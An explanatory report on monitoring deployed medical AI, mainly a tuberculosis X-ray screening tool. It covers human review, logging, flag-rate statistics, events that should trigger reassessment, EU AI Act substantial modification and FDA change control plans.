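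The 2025 and 2026 tests of Whisper and eye-screening products show that systems in use still have trouble detecting unsuitable inputs. Whisper often produced text for recordings without speech, and the product that Duggal and colleagues chose accepted nearly all the eyes whose images specialists considered unreadable. Google's system made the opposite error, rejecting more images than specialists did. These results describe whole products, not the distance method in particular, and mostly concern poor or empty inputs. A sharp image from a patient outside the intended group is probably harder to detect.

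### Human review

A person can notice things that no automatic check covers, such as a patient who is obviously ill although the software has cleared her. This protection is weaker than it looks, because reviewers run out of time and wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, as they did the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

A clinic can test whether the doctor reviewing the software's results catches its mistakes. With her agreement, it could occasionally add an old X-ray of a confirmed case that the software had wrongly cleared, and count how many of these she finds. Twenty such X-rays would give only a rough figure, but they would be enough to show if she had stopped checking the images.

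Many organisations could not show that review takes place. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. IAPP would rather see a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a rule for when to intervene and whom to tell, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

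### Contracts, labels and instructions

A contract can deter an organisation that has something to lose, provided the developer can detect a breach and act on it. A developer that runs its software on its own servers can cut customers off, as Amazon did when it suspended police use of face matching, but no developer can take back a model that anyone can download. Even if the tuberculosis company ran its software on its own servers, it would see images arriving but couldn't tell whether a doctor was reading them.

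There is little evidence that usage terms change behaviour. If Adam Raine broke OpenAI's terms, as the company maintains, the terms did not stop him. Contracts are probably more useful for obtaining information, such as notice of an update, than for preventing misuse.

Labels and instructions are the weakest measure, since nothing happens when somebody ignores them. OpenAI's warning about Whisper did not stop health systems from adopting a tool based on the model. Labels and instructions are still necessary, because even a careful deployer can't respect an unstated limit. A warning is more likely to work if people see it when they use the system, for example on the van's result slip, than if it is on page 60 of a manual.

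### What the logs must show

CEN treats logs partly as proof of proper use in its draft on logging, prEN 18229-1. It explains that traceability under the EU AI Act means being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working. The reconstruction must let an authority or the developer verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and operated "within the boundaries of its intended purpose".

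For the tuberculosis software, a useful log entry would therefore include:

- the software version and the decision threshold
- the patient's age and the model of the X-ray machine
- the outcome of each input check, and whether anyone overrode it
- the score and the result
- when a doctor opened the image, and what she concluded

CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. In the clinic, a clearance not followed by a doctor's reading would be such an event. A log of only the software's own actions would look perfect even after the doctor had stopped reading.

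Logs record only part of how a system is used. A log can record that an image was open for four seconds, but not whether the doctor was looking at it or whether an employer later demanded the result slip from a job applicant. To learn about those parts of the context, someone has to observe a working day or talk to patients.

CEN's explanation mentions verification by authorities and developers, and separately describes deployers as monitoring the system's operation. A clinic should therefore check before buying that it can read the logs without the company's help. Under the EU AI Act, deployers must keep only the logs they control, which may not include those on the company's servers. IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

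### When the flag rate falls

The simplest figure to monitor is the share of patients the software flags. In the clinic it should be 42%, because the software flags 90% of the 20% who are ill and 30% of the 80% who are not. Suppose the share falls to 36%.

The clinic should first consider whether the difference between 42% and 36% is due to chance. Among 200 patients, a true rate of 42% would usually produce an observed rate between 35% and 49%, so 36% would be weak evidence of a change. Among 1,000 patients, the usual range is 39% to 45%, so 36% would mean that something has almost certainly changed.

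| Per 1,000 patients | As expected | Prevalence falls to 10% | Sensitivity falls to 60% | Specificity rises to 77.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| True flags | 180 | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| False flags | 240 | 270 | 240 | 180 |
| All flags | 420 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Cleared patients who are ill | 3.4% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 3.1% |

The flag rate is the same in all three cases. A fall in prevalence is good, and a rise in specificity is even better, but a fall in sensitivity means the software misses four times as many people as before.

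To tell these explanations apart, the clinic has to give some patients a reference test, such as a sputum test, regardless of the software's result. The most informative patients to test are those the software cleared. A random sample of 100 of them should contain one or two cases if prevalence has fallen, about three if specificity has risen, and 12 or 13 if sensitivity has fallen. This sample is large enough to detect the dangerous change, a fall in sensitivity, but not to distinguish between the two harmless ones. To do that, the clinic can test flagged patients, of whom 25% will be ill if prevalence has fallen and 50% if specificity has risen.

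A steady flag rate can also be misleading, because two changes can cancel out. If prevalence rises to 30% while sensitivity falls to 70%, the software will still flag 42% of patients, but it will miss 90 people in every 1,000 instead of 20. The clinic therefore needs some reference tests even when nothing seems wrong.

The van's flag rate would barely change if the software missed more cases. With 1% prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would reduce the flag rate from 30.6% to 30.3%. Software that found no cases would still flag 29.7%. The programme could run a fixed set of X-rays of confirmed cases through the software every week, which would quickly reveal a fault in a new version. But those images never change, so this check can't detect problems arising from the van's own machine or visitors. The programme still needs the radiologist's sample of cleared images to detect those.

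### Events that should reopen the assessment

Monitoring reveals some changes only after they have harmed people. Other changes are easy to predict, and the deployer can list in advance those that require reassessing the requirements and tests.

| Event | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New users | A nurse takes over from the radiographer | Image quality, and how she explains a flag |
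| New site | The van adds a mining town to its route | Laboratory capacity, local lung disease and other entries on the context sheet |
| New equipment | A replacement X-ray machine | Images of confirmed cases from the new machine |
| New population | The clinic begins to treat children | Whether the instructions allow it, then a separate test |
| New model version | The company supplies an update | Old and new results on the same stored images |
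| More automation | The doctor reads only flagged images | The risk rating, and then every requirement that depends on it |

Some events call for less than a full local validation. Comparing two versions on stored images takes an afternoon, but the deployer should look at individual results as well as totals. If both versions find 125 of 139 cases, sensitivity is unchanged, yet the new version may find eight cases the old one missed and miss eight that the old one found. The clinic needs to know if most of the newly missed cases are in older women.

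The clinic should treat more automation as the most serious event in the table, although it involves no new software and can happen without a decision, just because the doctor gets busier. The clinic should therefore set a numerical threshold, such as a review if she leaves more than 2% of cleared images unread in any month.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires a new assessment after some changes, but its list is narrower. A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Article 43, which the law firm Mishcon de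 Reya reproduces, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will keep using the system. However, CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, which does not require new tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

CERRE describes a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses video recordings. If nobody assessed these changes in advance, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer takes on the developer's duties. The result is less clear if the retailer only extends the software to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cutoff through a menu the developer provided, though any of these changes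 could affect who gets a job.

Moving the tuberculosis van to a mining town does not change the software, and if the instructions allow screening in any community, it does not change the intended purpose either. The move could therefore make the software much less accurate without counting as a modification under the law, and a deployer that waited for a legal modification before reassessing would do so too late.

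Connected systems can cause the same problem. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before an operation. A second system, on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alarm limits. A planned update from the risk system's developer makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose it now classes 20 of every 100 of them as high-risk, instead of 30. The ten no longer classed as high-risk will get looser alarm limits, although nobody has tested whether the ward system detects deterioration in such patients in time. Each product may still comply, but the combination has become more dangerous. Only the hospital knows that the two are connected, so it has to do the test.

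The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as EU authorities already do for medical software. Until the guidelines are issued, whether a change qualifies depends largely on what the original assessment covered. A developer that assesses a wide range of possible changes has more work at the start but fewer reassessments later.

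### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has a more developed system for planned changes. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a medical device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the final guidance covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning.

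According to Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a software vendor's summary of a related FDA draft for all devices, each change in such a plan must be specific, testable and within the device's intended use. The tuberculosis company could therefore use the plan to retrain its software on images from new portable machines, but not to extend clinic-only software to a van where nobody reads the images.

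*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the use of a plan for Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The plan was part of the system's original FDA authorisation. When the developer later updated the diagnostic model, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developer also had to show that the update was not inferior to the previous version for particular groups of patients.

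These are sensible conditions, but comparing each version only with the one before it can let small losses add up. "Not inferior" usually means not worse by more than a set margin. If a plan allowed a margin of two percentage points, five updates could reduce sensitivity in a small group by ten points without breaking the rule, while the average for all patients stayed on target. A developer can avoid this by also comparing every version with the original.

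European law also allows changes that the developer has planned and assessed beforehand, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. This avoids untested updates, but a fixed model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. The proposed reform would add change control plans to EU device law. These plans would help only with changes that developers can foresee at the time of application, and developers of the most innovative systems often cannot foresee them.

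### Where information gets lost

Developers and deployers each have information the other needs, such as what the company changed in the latest version and which of the clinic's patients later turned out to be ill. The EU AI Act requires the company to run a system for collecting experience from use, and the clinic must, where relevant, pass on what it finds when it monitors the software according to the instructions. If the clinic identifies a serious incident, Article 26 of the Act requires it to tell the company immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

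This exchange can fail at the start if the instructions leave out what to look for. A clinic that doesn't know the expected flag rate is 42% will not notice that 36% is low. The company's monitoring plan may contain the figure, but under the Act that plan is part of the technical documentation, which is for regulators and assessment bodies. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for these plans, and including a page for deployers would help.

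It can also fail because the person who discovers an error doesn't know that software was involved. If the van wrongly clears a woman in March and a hospital diagnoses her the following January, the hospital's doctor has no reason to contact a software company. The programme could ask local hospitals for a regular list of new tuberculosis cases and match it against its own records, while protecting patients' privacy.

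Even when every clinic knows about its missed cases, none may see a pattern. Suppose a faulty update raises misses from 20 to 25 a year in a clinic that sees 200 people with tuberculosis. Chance alone could easily produce 25, so the clinic has no clear reason to report anything. Across 40 such clinics, the total would rise from 800 to 1,000, which chance could not plausibly explain. Only the company can add up the figures, and it can do so only if clinics send them even when nothing seems wrong.

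Since the July 2026 amendments, a firm that fails to cooperate with a new provider under Article 25, or to make the required written agreement on information and access, can face the same level of fine as for breaching the main high-risk duties. These provisions do little for an ordinary clinic that uses the software as intended, because it is not a new provider.

The clinic can use its purchase contract to fill much of the gap. The contract could require 30 days' notice of any update, with a list of changes, and give the clinic the right to keep the old version until it has compared the two on its own images. In return, the clinic could send the company monthly totals of flags, rejected images and confirmed cases, even when all of them look normal.
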